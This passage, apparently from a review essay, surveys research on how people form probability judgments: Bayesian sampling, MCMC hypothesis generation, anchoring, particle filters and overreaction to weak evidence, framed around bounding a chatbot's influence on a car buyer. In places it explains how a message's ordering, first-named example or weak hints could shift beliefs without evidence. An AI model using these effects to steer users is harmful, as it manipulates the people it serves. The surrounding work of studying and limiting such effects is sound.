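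Zhu and colleagues designed an experiment around this disagreement. They asked 59 people from a student panel at the University of Warwick for 40 probabilities, three times each, about the weather on a random day in England. The events came in pairs that go together. Icy and frosty days are rare, while "normal" and "typical" days are common. One of the tests was another sum that ought to be zero:

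P(icy | frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) × P(not frosty) − P(icy) = 0

Under probability theory plus noise, this sum averages zero because the effects of misreading cancel out. The sampler predicts a sum above zero for the rare pair and below zero for the common pair. Zhu and colleagues tested four such sums for each pair. Seven of the eight differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts, and the eighth did not clearly differ from zero.

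Zhu and colleagues also fitted the theories to each participant's average answers. The Bayesian sampler fit best for 40 of the 59 participants (68%), the noise theory for 18, and the raw frequency for one. "Icy" and "frosty" are nearly synonyms, so people may have taken "icy or frosty" as one description instead of two options, but when they left out the "or" questions, the sampler still fit best for 63% of participants.

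Another 84 people answered questions about cold and rainy weather and about windy and cloudy weather. These events are only loosely related, so the theories predict almost the same sums, and the observed sums were close to zero. The sampler fit better for 52 people (62%) and the noise theory for 32.

When Zhu and colleagues compared the theories with every answer instead of the averages, the result depended on how many samples they allowed per judgment. When they allowed at most 17, the sampler did better in both experiments. When they allowed more, the theories tied in the icy-and-frosty experiment, and the noise theory did better in the other.

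Zhu and colleagues also point out that the noise theory could adopt their treatment of conditional probabilities. The two theories would then predict the same averages. The results on icy and frosty days are therefore evidence against Costello and Watts's treatment of conditional probabilities, but provide little evidence about whether people misread their samples.

### What individual answers show

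The Bayesian sampler implies a minimum and a maximum for a person's probability estimates. If an event happens in none of her N samples, she reports β / (N + 2β), and if it happens in all of them, she reports 100% minus that amount. With five samples and β = 1, her estimates should stay between 14% and 86%. Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, reanalysed the Warwick data and estimated these limits for each participant. In the experiment with 59 people, 41% of the answers were outside the limits, and in the experiment with 84 people, 60% were.

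Rounding might explain some of this, since about nine answers in ten were multiples of five. Powell therefore added rounding and random slips to both theories before comparing them. Fitting the sampler meant treating 43% of the answers as slips in one experiment and 26% in the other, compared with 11% and 4% for the noise theory. However, the sampler's account of conditional probabilities did better. Powell's final model combines the two theories, so that people imagine frosty days directly, as in the sampler, and then misread some of them.

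Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied how much people's repeated answers vary and supported the opposing view in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*. Researchers usually average out this variation, but Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Noise in Cognition* that it has a rich structure.

Take an event that a person believes to be impossible. If she misreads samples, her answer is sometimes zero and sometimes higher, so misreading raises both the average and the variance. If she hedges, she gives the same answer every time, which is above zero but has no variance. In general, if m is her average answer to a question, the variance of her answers is

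with misreading: m(1 − m) / N

with hedging: m(1 − m) / N − d(1 − d) / N

In both cases, the variance is a linear function of m(1 − m). The intercept is zero with misreading alone and negative with hedging.

Sundh and colleagues fitted this line to four experiments. Two were the Warwick experiments that Powell used, and two were new. In one of the new experiments, people judged the probability of future events such as an early general election in the UK. The line started below zero in all four experiments. Its slope implied that people draw only a few samples per judgment, and the estimates of β were between 0.24 and 0.35, close to the 0.27 from everyday language.

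These results also count against many heuristic theories. If people used a shortcut to compute a fixed answer and then added an error of constant size, the line would be flat and above zero. A defender of heuristics could propose a different kind of error, and Sundh and colleagues mention one rival family of models that can produce a line like the sampler's for some parameter settings.

Powell's findings conflict less with those of Sundh and colleagues than they seem to. Misreading doesn't shift the line, so a shift is evidence of hedging but doesn't rule out misreading as well. The hedging that Sundh and colleagues found is slight. Their estimates of d are between 0.04 and 0.08, which would exclude only answers very close to 0 or 100%. Powell's estimates of the total pull towards 50% are much larger, and for 37 people in the experiment on cold and windy weather they were above one third.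 Perhaps people hedge slightly and most of the pull comes from misreading. Sundh and colleagues suggest that a hybrid theory of this kind may be necessary, but neither paper tests one.

The evidence for hedging is also stronger for groups than for individuals. Only 76 of the 323 participants had a line that started significantly below zero. Sundh and colleagues say this is expected with three answers per question, and their simulations support this. But three answers are too few to show whether a particular person hedges.

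### Quantum probability and noisy perception

Some rival models don't assume that people reason with ordinary probabilities. *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quantum sequential sampler. The model uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which answering one question can change the answer to the next, but it doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. It is well suited to explaining order effects, such as the finding that the share of people who call Bill Clinton honest depends on whether the pollster has already asked about Al Gore. The Bayesian sampler draws fresh samples for each question, so it predicts no such effect.

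*Quantum Sequential Sampler*, a conference paper, also reports state-of-the-art performance for the quantum model on what was then the largest dataset of probability judgments. Huang and Busemeyer compared the model with the Bayesian sampler and the noise theory, and looked at scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. People with higher scores committed fewer fallacies, and the quantum model captured this trend best. The other two theories also had difficulty with the average values of one group of sums. Huang and Busemeyer found limitations in the quantum model too, but their comparison is a reason not to limit the debate to hedging and misreading.

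*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) places the distortion at an earlier stage. Suppose someone looks at a cloud of dots, 30% of them black, and has to judge what percentage are black. In the model, her brain registers the proportion as a noisy signal, and she uses Bayes' rule to combine that signal with a prior into a best guess.

They fitted the model to existing data from 86 people who judged dots, 75 who priced lotteries and 153 who chose between gambles. In all three datasets, the signal was most precise near 0 and 100%. This keeps distortion small at both ends of the scale, where the Bayesian sampler and the noise theory predict the most distortion. The judgments of dots also varied less around 50% than on either side of it, whereas sampling predicts the most variation around 50%.

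In a new experiment, Tong and colleagues showed 26 people proportions that clustered around two values. The participants' guesses drifted towards the nearer value, which suggests they had learned a new prior within the session. The prior in the Bayesian sampler is supposed to be the same for every question.

Tong and colleagues didn't test the sampler, so their result doesn't refute it. Their participants saw or read a proportion, whereas the Warwick participants had to produce one from memory or imagination. The two tasks may well involve different mental processes. If so, we need different models of the person for a chatbot that quotes a failure rate and for one that describes a breakdown.

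People may also switch between methods. *Noise and Bias*, a talk from March 2026, describes two experiments, one on probability judgments and one on lotteries. Neither imprecise thinking alone nor simple shortcuts alone could explain the results, and a model that combined them did better.

### How a message could act on a sampler

The weather experiments measured people's beliefs without trying to change them. Still, the Bayesian sampler implies that a chatbot could change a person's stated probabilities by changing the question. It could ask the buyer to judge four faults one at a time, or ask about a breakdown on the motorway instead of any breakdown. An ideal observer would give consistent answers however the chatbot asked its questions.

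The motorway message instead brings one particular breakdown to mind. The basic Bayesian sampler cannot account for this effect, because it draws each sample independently from the buyer's underlying belief. A message without evidence does not change that belief, so her average judgment stays the same. The planted failure in the table above was an assumption added to the model. Zhu and colleagues recognise the problem and expect a more realistic model to start from some case and move on to similar ones, as the model in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) does. In such a model, the case that a message mentions can become the starting point.

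## How the first idea mentioned shapes a judgment

A car buyer who has just pictured worn bearings in a gearbox is more likely to think next of a leaking seal than of a flat battery. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a statistical method, draws samples in a similar way. Each sample is a small change from the last, so the early ones depend on the starting point. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) proposes MCMC as a model of how hypotheses come to mind. If this model is right, a message can change a judgment just by supplying the first hypothesis.

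Drawing independent samples from the posterior would be hard because a person would have to weigh each hypothesis against all the others to know how often it should come up. For example, a doctor who considers every combination of eight diseases would have to weigh 256 possible diagnoses. With MCMC, she only has to compare two diagnoses at a time.

1. She starts from a hypothesis. If the question or a message mentions one, she starts there. Otherwise, one comes to mind in proportion to its prior probability.
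2. She thinks of an alternative, usually one similar to the hypothesis she has in mind. Statisticians call this a local proposal.
3. She compares the two. If the alternative is at least as probable, she switches to it. If it is less probable, she switches with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so she takes up an alternative that is a quarter as probable one time in four.
4. She counts whichever hypothesis she now has in mind as a sample, even if it is the same as before, and returns to step 2.

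Her judgment of a hypothesis is its share of the samples. For a current hypothesis h, an alternative h′ and evidence d, the acceptance rule in step 3 is

P(switch) = min(1, [P(d | h′) × P(h′)] / [P(d | h) × P(h)])

The denominator of Bayes' rule, which sums over every hypothesis, cancels out of this ratio. With enough samples, each hypothesis's share of them would match its posterior probability wherever she started, but if she stops early, her starting hypothesis gets too much weight.

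### Two hypotheses and five samples

Suppose the buyer believes the gearbox has a 20% chance of being faulty and an 80% chance of being sound, and she thinks of the other possibility half the time. When she has "faulty" in mind, she always accepts "sound" when she thinks of it, because it is more probable, so she switches with probability 0.5. When she has "sound" in mind, she accepts "faulty" only a quarter of the times she thinks of it (0.2 / 0.8), so she switches with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

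The table shows how likely she is to have "faulty" in mind at each of five samples, counting the starting point as the first.

| Sample | A message mentions a faulty gearbox | A message mentions a sound gearbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% |
| 4 | 24% | 19% |
| 5 | 22% | 20% |
| Average judgment | 45% | 14% |

Her average judgment is 45% if the fault came up first and 14% if the sound gearbox came up first, although neither message told her anything about the car. With twenty samples, the averages are 26% and 18%.

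At each step, the distance from 20% shrinks to 0.375 of what it was (1 − 0.5 − 0.125). When the fault comes first, her average judgment after N samples is therefore

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.375ᴺ) / (0.625 × N)

If nobody mentions either possibility, she starts from "faulty" one time in five, and her judgment averages exactly 20%. With five samples, mentioning the fault adds 25 percentage points and mentioning the sound gearbox takes away only 6. The less probable idea has the larger effect because she was less likely to start from it anyway. (The example leaves out the Bayesian sampler's correction for small samples, which would pull all these figures towards 50%.)

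### Naming examples can raise or lower a judgment

Unpacking means describing an event by naming some of its instances, as in "worn bearings or any other gearbox fault". This doesn't change the meaning, but it raises or lowers people's estimates depending on which instances are named.

Suppose the car makes a grinding noise and the buyer has seven possible causes in mind. Two are in the gearbox: worn bearings, at 48%, and a cracked casing, at 2%. The other five, such as a loose exhaust, are elsewhere in the car and have a probability of 10% each. From any cause, she is equally likely to think next of each of the others. The question is how probable it is that the noise comes from the gearbox. (The numbers are invented.)

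| Example in the question | Average judgment, five samples | Average judgment, twenty samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Worn bearings | 75% | 57% |
| Cracked casing | 45% | 48% |

Because worn bearings are so probable, she rejects most alternatives to them and keeps counting gearbox faults. A cracked casing is so improbable that she accepts the first alternative she thinks of, and five of the six alternatives are outside the gearbox. If she accepts one of those five, she may spend several samples on exhausts and other parts before returning to the gearbox.

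Dasgupta and colleagues tested for both effects with a guessing game. Participants imagined that a friend was looking at a photo and had named one object in it, such as a table. They then judged, from 0 to 100, how likely the photo was to contain any object beginning with C. Some participants saw only that question, some saw typical examples first ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object"), and some saw unusual ones first (a cannon, a cow, a canoe). The researchers derived the model's predictions from a database of real scenes with hand-labelled objects.

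| Experiment | People | Conditions | Typical examples | Unusual examples | Samples in best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 20 seconds to answer | Raised judgments | Lowered judgments | 230 |
| 2 | 180 | Same examples with different objects | No clear effect | Lowered judgments | 230 |
| 3 | 62 | 5 seconds, with more pay for speed | Raised judgments | Lowered judgments | 170 |
| 4 | 69 | Three digits to remember | Raised judgments | Lowered judgments | 110 |

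The second experiment tested whether the effect came from how well the examples fitted the scene or from the words themselves. A cabin and a crosswalk are typical near a road and unusual near a sink, while a cup and a coffee maker are the reverse. In each scene, people's judgments were lower when the examples were the pair that was out of place.

If people who are hurried or distracted draw fewer samples, both effects should be larger for them, but the evidence only partly supports this. Among the hurried participants, typical examples raised fast answers more than slow ones, but unusual examples lowered both about equally. The paper's closing summary nevertheless says time pressure strengthened the effect of unusual examples. Remembering digits strengthened the effect of unusual examples compared with the first experiment, but did not clearly change the effect of typical ones. The best-fitting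 number of samples fell from 230 to 170 and 110, but the researchers also let the assumed number of hidden objects in the photo fall from six to three and two, so we can't attribute the changes in the effects to fewer samples alone.

Even 110 samples is far more than the few per judgment that Sundh and colleagues estimated, partly because MCMC samples often repeat the same hypothesis. In the two-hypothesis example, twenty MCMC samples provide only as much information as nine or ten independent ones, and the reduction could be much greater with thousands of possible objects. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that 230 samples may contain only a few different hypotheses.

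The lowering effect is the better evidence for MCMC, because it appeared in all four experiments and most rival theories can't explain it. If people drew samples independently, naming a cow could only add one to the count of objects beginning with C. Under Costello and Watts's theory of misread samples, naming examples can't lower a judgment either. The raising effect is less reliable. It was missing from the second experiment, and an earlier study by Sloman and colleagues found it for only one question, about guns from a hardware store, with a staple gun as the example. In simulations by Dasgupta and colleagues, the raising effect fades after fewer samples than the lowering effect does, so it may appear only when people have to answer quickly.

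### True information that lowers a judgment

Dasgupta and colleagues also simulated a doctor who considers eight diseases, half of them respiratory and half gastrointestinal. The doctor hears that a patient with fever, nausea and fatigue had a grandmother with stomach cancer. This is weak evidence for a gastrointestinal disease, so the simulation raises the prior probability of stomach cancer from 5% to 6%. But it makes stomach cancer, an improbable explanation of these symptoms, the starting point for the doctor's sampling. When the doctor takes few samples, the estimated probability that the patient has any gastrointestinal disease falls. Experiments on people have found the same pattern, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect.

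A sender could use this to lower a belief with a true statement that should raise it. The sender could also raise a belief by naming implausible alternatives, since the listener quickly abandons them for something else. In the simulation, the doctor judges a respiratory disease more probable when the question lists unlikely gastrointestinal diseases as the alternatives.

People also give a lower probability to explanations they came up with themselves than other people give to the same explanations when they receive them. In the model, someone who finds the best explanation has already considered several alternatives and counted them, while someone who receives it starts there and rejects most of the alternatives that come next. A chatbot that offers a diagnosis puts its user in the position of receiving an explanation, though no experiment in the paper involved a chatbot.

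### Anchoring

In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants first said whether African countries made up a larger or smaller percentage of the United Nations' members than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, called the anchor, and don't adjust far enough.

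MCMC gives this explanation a mechanism. The anchor is the first hypothesis, and each adjustment is a small proposed change that the person accepts or rejects by the rule above. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, found that such a process can give reasonably accurate answers long before it has shaken off its starting point, so someone with limited time may do well to stop early. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, developed the model further with three co-authors. After t adjustments from an anchor a, the average estimate of a quantity whose correct value is x is roughly

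rᵗ × a + (1 − rᵗ) × x

Here r is the share of the bias that survives each adjustment. If r is 0.9, 59% of the distance between the anchor and the correct value remains after five adjustments, and 12% after twenty.

The person in this model reports the number she ends on, while the person in Dasgupta and colleagues' model counts every sample, including the first, so a message's influence on her lasts longer. If the buyer in the two-hypothesis example reported only her last sample, a mention of the fault would leave her estimate at 22% after five samples and almost exactly 20% after twenty. If she counted every sample, her estimate would be 45% after five and 26% after twenty.

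Lieder fitted the model to published experiments. In one, people answered 15 questions after seeing a low or a high anchor, and on average the low-anchor and high-anchor estimates differed by 48% of the distance between the anchors. The model gave 53%, with 29 adjustments. In another, people adjusted from a number they thought of themselves, such as 100°C when estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. They covered 101% of the distance to the correct value when they could concentrate, and 72% when they also had to remember eight letters. The model gave 102% with 60 adjustments and 83% with 14.

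Paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring on numbers they thought of themselves, but usually not on numbers the experimenter supplied. The model also accounts for this difference, without the two separate processes that some psychologists had inferred. Lieder found that people know less about the quantities used in experiments with supplied numbers. When all the numbers near the anchor seem about equally plausible, a person accepts adjustments in both directions, and these largely cancel out. In the simulation, rewards raised the number of adjustments from five to nine. This took people from 66% to 78% of the way to the correct value when the anchor was their own, but left them at 44% when it was supplied.

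The model explains many findings with one process, but its fits are looser than they first appear. Lieder estimated the size of the adjustments and the cost of making them separately for most experiments. The resulting number of adjustments ranges from 5 to 1,000. In one experiment, rewards supposedly raised it across that whole range, and the model predicted a 42% reduction in anchoring, but the actual reduction was 8%. Setting a limit on manipulation would require knowing the size, cost and number of adjustments in advance.

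### Buses, points and penalties

A stronger test is to change the penalty for taking time to think and see whether anchoring changes with it. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, did this with a game about buses. Participants saw a timetable, ten past departure times and the moment when a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when he would leave. They lost 30 points for every second they took in some rounds, and 10 points for every unit of error in some rounds. The analysis of the first experiment included 24 people, who had to find their own starting point. The analysis of the second included 43, who first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time, set three minutes after either the first or the second scheduled bus.

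The table shows how much of the distance from the estimated anchor to the actual departure time people covered.

| Penalties | Own anchor | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted further from the anchor when errors were penalized more heavily, and less when taking time was, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or been given it. In the second experiment, they predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes after the late anchor and 10.0 minutes after the early one.

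The percentages probably overstate anchoring. The actual departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, which in this analysis looks like adjusting too little. But a perfect forecaster's predictions would not have depended on the penalties or on an arbitrary time in the question, so the effects of these two factors on people's predictions are better evidence of anchoring.

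It's also unclear how much of the effect is influence without evidence. Lieder and colleagues mention that people may take a supplied anchor as a hint that the answer is nearby, in which case they are responding to what they believe is evidence. This is often sensible outside the laboratory, because someone who asks whether a repair will cost more than £800 usually has a reason for choosing that figure. The hint explanation fits the bus question better than the wheel of fortune, where the number was plainly irrelevant. To measure influence without evidence, an experimenter has to make sure that participants know where the anchor came from.

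### One question changes the answer to the next

People may also save effort by reusing their earlier conclusions, a strategy computer scientists call amortized inference. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues tested this in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (2017) by adding a second question to the photo game. After judging how likely the photo was to contain an object beginning with C, participants judged how likely it was to contain one beginning with C or R. The first question came with typical examples, unusual examples or none, and the second always came without examples.

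In the first experiment, with 84 people, unusual examples in the first question lowered the answers to both questions, while typical examples raised only the first answer. In the second experiment, with 80 people, typical examples raised both answers and unusual ones again lowered both, though the effect of unusual examples on the second answer was of borderline statistical significance.

People could reuse their work on the first question by keeping all the samples and adding new ones, or by keeping only the final number and adding to it. To find out which they do, the researchers gave participants digits to remember during one of the two questions. Someone who is distracted during the first question draws fewer samples, so the examples bias that answer more. This larger bias should carry over to the second answer if people keep only the number, but the effect should shrink if they keep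 the samples, because there are fewer biased ones to reuse. The carry-over was largest when the distraction came during the first question, which supports the view that people keep only the number.

People also seemed to reuse an answer only when it helped. When the second question shared no letter with the first ("T or R" after a question about C), the examples had no clear effect on the second answer. When participants had to remember digits during the second question, they remembered them better if they could build on their first answer, as we would expect if reuse saved effort.

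A biased judgment can therefore outlast the message that caused it. Suppose the motorway message leads the buyer to estimate a 45% chance that the gearbox is faulty. Later a friend asks how likely it is that either the gearbox or the clutch is faulty. She estimates 10% for the clutch, assumes the two faults cannot occur together, and answers 55%. If her gearbox estimate had been 20%, she would have said 30%. The friend's question was neutral, so a verifier that checked each message by itself would find nothing wrong with it. So the human model has to record the conclusions the person has already reached and predict when she will reuse them. Two experiments about objects in photos are weak evidence for such predictions.

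### Confidence and response times

The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler extends the same idea to other kinds of behaviour. "Autocorrelated" means that each sample resembles the one before it. Suppose someone briefly sees a cloud of 24 dots. An experimenter could ask for an estimate of the number, a range that probably contains it, or the probability that there were more than 25 dots. The experimenter could also ask the person to choose between "more than 25" and "fewer", time the choice, and ask how confident they are. Zhu and colleagues derive all six measures from one stream of samples, each of which is a possible number of dots.

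Many older models of choice assume that the senses deliver noisy evidence and that people add it up correctly until they have enough. In the standard version, right and wrong choices take equally long on average, but in experiments they don't. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the variation in people's answers to sampling. Two people with the same beliefs and the same evidence could then answer differently because different possibilities came to mind. Zhu and colleagues aim to reproduce the general patterns across many tasks, not to give a precise numerical account of any one task.

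To set a limit on manipulation, response times and confidence could help estimate how many samples a particular person draws, which can't be worked out from average judgments. If both depend on the same samples, an AI system might be able to narrow down the number from ordinary conversation, without deliberately testing the user. Nobody appears to have tried this with persuasive messages.

### Putting a size on influence without evidence

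Where an ideal observer would ignore the motorway message, MCMC assigns it an effect, and the effect depends on how much the buyer thinks.

Suppose we apply the made-up rule that a message must leave her belief within five percentage points of a reference belief, here the 20% she would report if nobody had mentioned the gearbox. In the two-hypothesis example, the motorway message takes her to 45% if she draws five samples and 26% if she draws twenty, so it breaks the rule in both cases. She would need 26 samples for the message to be acceptable. The model therefore suggests that giving her more time, or a reason to think further before she answers, could also fix the problem without changing the message's wording.

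But the size of the effect depends on which hypotheses the buyer considers and which ones she thinks of together. In the two-hypothesis example, the message counts as a mention of "faulty". A verifier could instead treat a breakdown on the motorway with children in the back as one unusual instance of a gearbox failure, like the cracked casing. The message might then lower the buyer's estimate.

Mentioning the cracked casing doesn't always lower her average judgment. In the example with seven causes, she was equally likely to think of any cause next. Suppose instead that the two gearbox faults bring each other to mind. After thinking of one, she thinks of the other half the time and of each outside cause a tenth of the time. Her probabilities are the same as before, but with five samples, mentioning the cracked casing now raises her average judgment from 50% to 60% instead of lowering it to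 45%. We can't tell from the photo experiments which version is closer to the truth. Dasgupta and colleagues made every alternative equally likely to come up next to avoid strong assumptions about which objects bring each other to mind.

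## Updating as evidence arrives piece by piece

A car buyer who sampled hypotheses by MCMC would have to reconsider all the evidence after every new message. A particle filter, another sampling method, avoids this. The buyer carries forward a few hypotheses, called particles, and adjusts them when a new message arrives. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, argue that methods like this could explain how people with limited memory approximate Bayes' rule.

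### How a hypothesis gets lost

A simple particle filter has four steps.

1. The buyer starts with a few hypotheses, drawn according to her prior. The same hypothesis can appear more than once.
2. When evidence arrives, she weights each particle by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.
3. She draws a new set of the same size from the old one, in proportion to the weights. Hypotheses that fit the evidence tend to multiply, and those that fit badly tend to drop out.
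4. She judges the probability of a hypothesis by its share of the set.

With thousands of particles, the shares come close to the correct posterior. With only a few, a hypothesis can drop out by chance, and it can't return because step 3 draws only from the hypotheses she still has.

Suppose the buyer has four particles, two with a faulty gearbox and two with a sound one. A mechanic's report is four times as likely if the gearbox is faulty, and the car's service record is four times as likely if it is sound. The two cancel out, so an ideal observer ends at 50% in either order. If the buyer reads the mechanic's report first, each new particle she draws has an 80% chance of being "faulty", and there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four are. If they are, the service record can't change her mind, because she has no "sound" particle left to give more weight to. Averaged over all possible draws,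 her final belief that the gearbox is faulty is 62% if she reads the mechanic's report first and 38% if she reads the service record first. With a hundred particles, the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to about one.

A seller who knew this would put the favourable document first. Statisticians often add a step, as in MCMC, that lets a particle move to a nearby hypothesis, so that a lost hypothesis can return. The buyer could do something similar by stopping to ask what else could be true.

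Messages that carry no evidence could also have an effect. Suppose she redraws her particles after every message, even one that merely summarises what she just said. The weights are then equal, but the draw is still random. After ten such messages, there is a 93% chance that her four particles all agree, and they are as likely to agree on a faulty gearbox as on a sound one. Her belief would still average 50% over many such conversations. (Statisticians limit this problem by redrawing only when the weights have become uneven, and people may do something similar.)

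### Sorting objects into groups

Sanborn and colleagues tested the particle filter on category learning. They started from a model by the psychologist John Anderson, in which people sort objects into clusters and use an object's cluster to predict its other features. Exact inference is impractical because there are so many possible groupings, 115,975 for just ten objects.

Anderson's shortcut was to put each new object in the most probable cluster and never revise that assignment. In the particle filter, each particle is one complete grouping of the objects seen so far, and a new object joins a cluster at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Even a single particle can learn this way because its hypothesis grows with every object, whereas a single particle in the gearbox example would never change.

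Anderson and Matessa had tested the effect of presentation order with 40 people. Each person studied the same 16 items, but the first eight emphasised either the first two features or the last two. Participants then saw all the items on a sheet of paper and divided them into two groups of eight. Twenty-five of them (62.5%) split the items by a feature that the first eight had emphasised. Sanborn and colleagues found that Anderson's shortcut predicts this result every time, a single particle predicts it 63% of the time, and a hundred particles predict it 52% of the time.

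The match with a single particle is striking, but 40 people are too few to establish that model. A count of 25 is only about 2.4 times as likely if the true rate is 63% as if it is 52%. The evidence against Anderson's shortcut is much stronger, because 15 people did something the shortcut rules out.

Other experiments also favour random assignment. When a category contains an odd member that resembles the other category, people misclassify it at first and start getting it right at different times. A single particle reproduces this because it can put the odd item in a separate cluster at any point, whereas Anderson's shortcut tends to put it back where it went the first time. The single particle fitted these data better at all 80 parameter settings that Sanborn and colleagues tried, but the shortcut did at least as well on two older experiments.

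A person with one particle has one interpretation and sticks to it, but the average over many such people is much closer to the correct posterior. A model of human belief updating could therefore predict a group's average beliefs well and still be wrong about nearly everyone in the group.

### Keeping a theory until something counts against it

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, proposed an even simpler rule. A person keeps her current hypothesis as long as the evidence fits it, and otherwise draws a new one from the posterior. When evidence can fit a hypothesis to varying degrees, one version of the rule has her keep the hypothesis with a probability equal to its likelihood.

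Suppose 100 buyers see the mechanic's original test, which comes out positive for 90% of faulty gearboxes and 30% of sound ones. At first, 20 believe the gearbox is faulty and 80 believe it is sound. After a positive result, 18 of the 20 keep their view, as do 24 of the 80. The other 58 draw again from the posterior, which gives "faulty" a 43% probability, so about 25 of them end up believing the gearbox is faulty. In total, about 43 buyers now believe this, which matches Bayes' rule for the group even though 42 buyers never reconsidered.

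Bonawitz and colleagues tested the rule on adults and preschoolers, who guessed what caused an effect and revised their guesses as evidence came in. The causes always worked in one task and only some of the time in the other. Both age groups behaved as the rule predicts. But the rule doesn't explain the hardest step, which is drawing a new hypothesis from the full posterior, with all the earlier evidence taken into account.

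Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017) avoid this problem in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, plank by plank. In their model, a learner holds one theory of what causes what and revises it by reconsidering one causal link at a time. In three experiments, people learned how small systems worked by intervening on their parts, and their behaviour supported the model. Someone who learns this way may never reach the correct theory if it differs from her own in two links and changing either one alone makes her theory fit the evidence worse.

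### Early evidence doesn't always win

A particle filter with few particles favours early evidence, but people sometimes give most weight to whatever they heard last. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured both tendencies with a single number, β. If β is positive, the weight of a piece of evidence that is k rounds old is

exp(−β × k)

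With β = 0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago has 37% of its original weight. If β is negative, the first piece of evidence counts fully and each later piece counts for less. If β is zero, all evidence counts equally.

In their game, one of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Players pressed buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then named the odd one out. The 46 people who played all 100 games answered correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the best possible strategy. They lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing uninformative buttons and 5.8 by misusing what they had seen. The best performers had a β close to zero, so the order of the evidence had little effect on their answers.

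This doesn't refute the particle filter. All the hypotheses were shown as buttons on a screen, so a player who had given up on one could see it again in the next round. Order may matter more when people have to think of the hypotheses themselves, as the buyer does when she wonders what is making a noise. If so, a chatbot that keeps the alternatives in view would reduce the advantage of whatever it mentioned first.

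### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

Even when order plays no part, people can misjudge how much a piece of evidence should change their beliefs. Most laboratory studies have found that they react too little. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that the studies in a standard survey of this work used fairly strong evidence. In all of the more than 500 experimental conditions with simple two-way signals, the signal was right at least 60% of the time.

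They gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. Each person started at 50%, so a signal that was right 55% of the time should have taken her to 55%. People overreacted to signals below 60% and underreacted to those above two thirds. They treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the perceived strength is on average

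0.88 × S^0.76

The table shows what this formula implies for someone who starts at 50%.

| Belief by Bayes' rule | Belief by the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |

The overreaction is tiny for any one signal, but it could add up over a long conversation full of weak hints. Ten signals of 51% in the same direction should take someone to 60%, but she would reach 68% if she misjudged each one separately by this formula. She might not go that far, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people underreact to the number of signals.

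The Bayesian sampler and probability theory plus noise cannot explain why people overreact to weak signals, because both models pull estimates towards 50%. Augenblick and colleagues also compared signals that were equally informative about the answer but had different probabilities of appearing, and concluded that people misperceive the strength of the signal. A model that distorts only the final probability therefore misidentifies the source of the error.

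Their explanation is that people perceive a signal's strength imprecisely and shift their estimate towards a middle value. Participants who gave more variable answers made larger errors in both directions, as this predicts, and those with more practice made smaller ones.

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) offers a related account of why some studies find that people neglect the prior while others find that they neglect the evidence. Under its theory of learned inference, people learn a general way of getting from a question to an answer instead of working out each posterior afresh. Because their capacity is limited, this method works best for the kinds of question they usually meet. People who have usually seen decisive evidence learn to rely on it and neglect the prior, while those who have usually seen uninformative evidence learn to stay near the prior.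 Dasgupta and colleagues could make people underreact to either the prior or the evidence by changing the mix of problems in an experiment.

An extreme case shows how such a system could also produce the pattern in the table. Suppose someone can't distinguish weak evidence, which should take her from 50% to 60%, from strong evidence, which should take her to 90%. If she has met both equally often, a compromise halfway between them on the logarithmic scale takes her to 79% every time. If nine in ten of her past problems involved weak evidence, the compromise is 64%, and she badly underreacts to strong evidence. If nine in ten involved strong evidence, it is 88%, and she badly overreacts to weak evidence. (This example is invented, and the theory allows for much subtler responses.)

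If learned inference is right, the point at which overreaction turns into underreaction (64% in this experiment) should depend on a person's experience. A limit on manipulation would then have to account for the kinds of source the person is used to. Someone who has mostly dealt with careful advisers, for example, may take a chatbot's casual remark too seriously.

### Measuring overreaction without knowing the evidence

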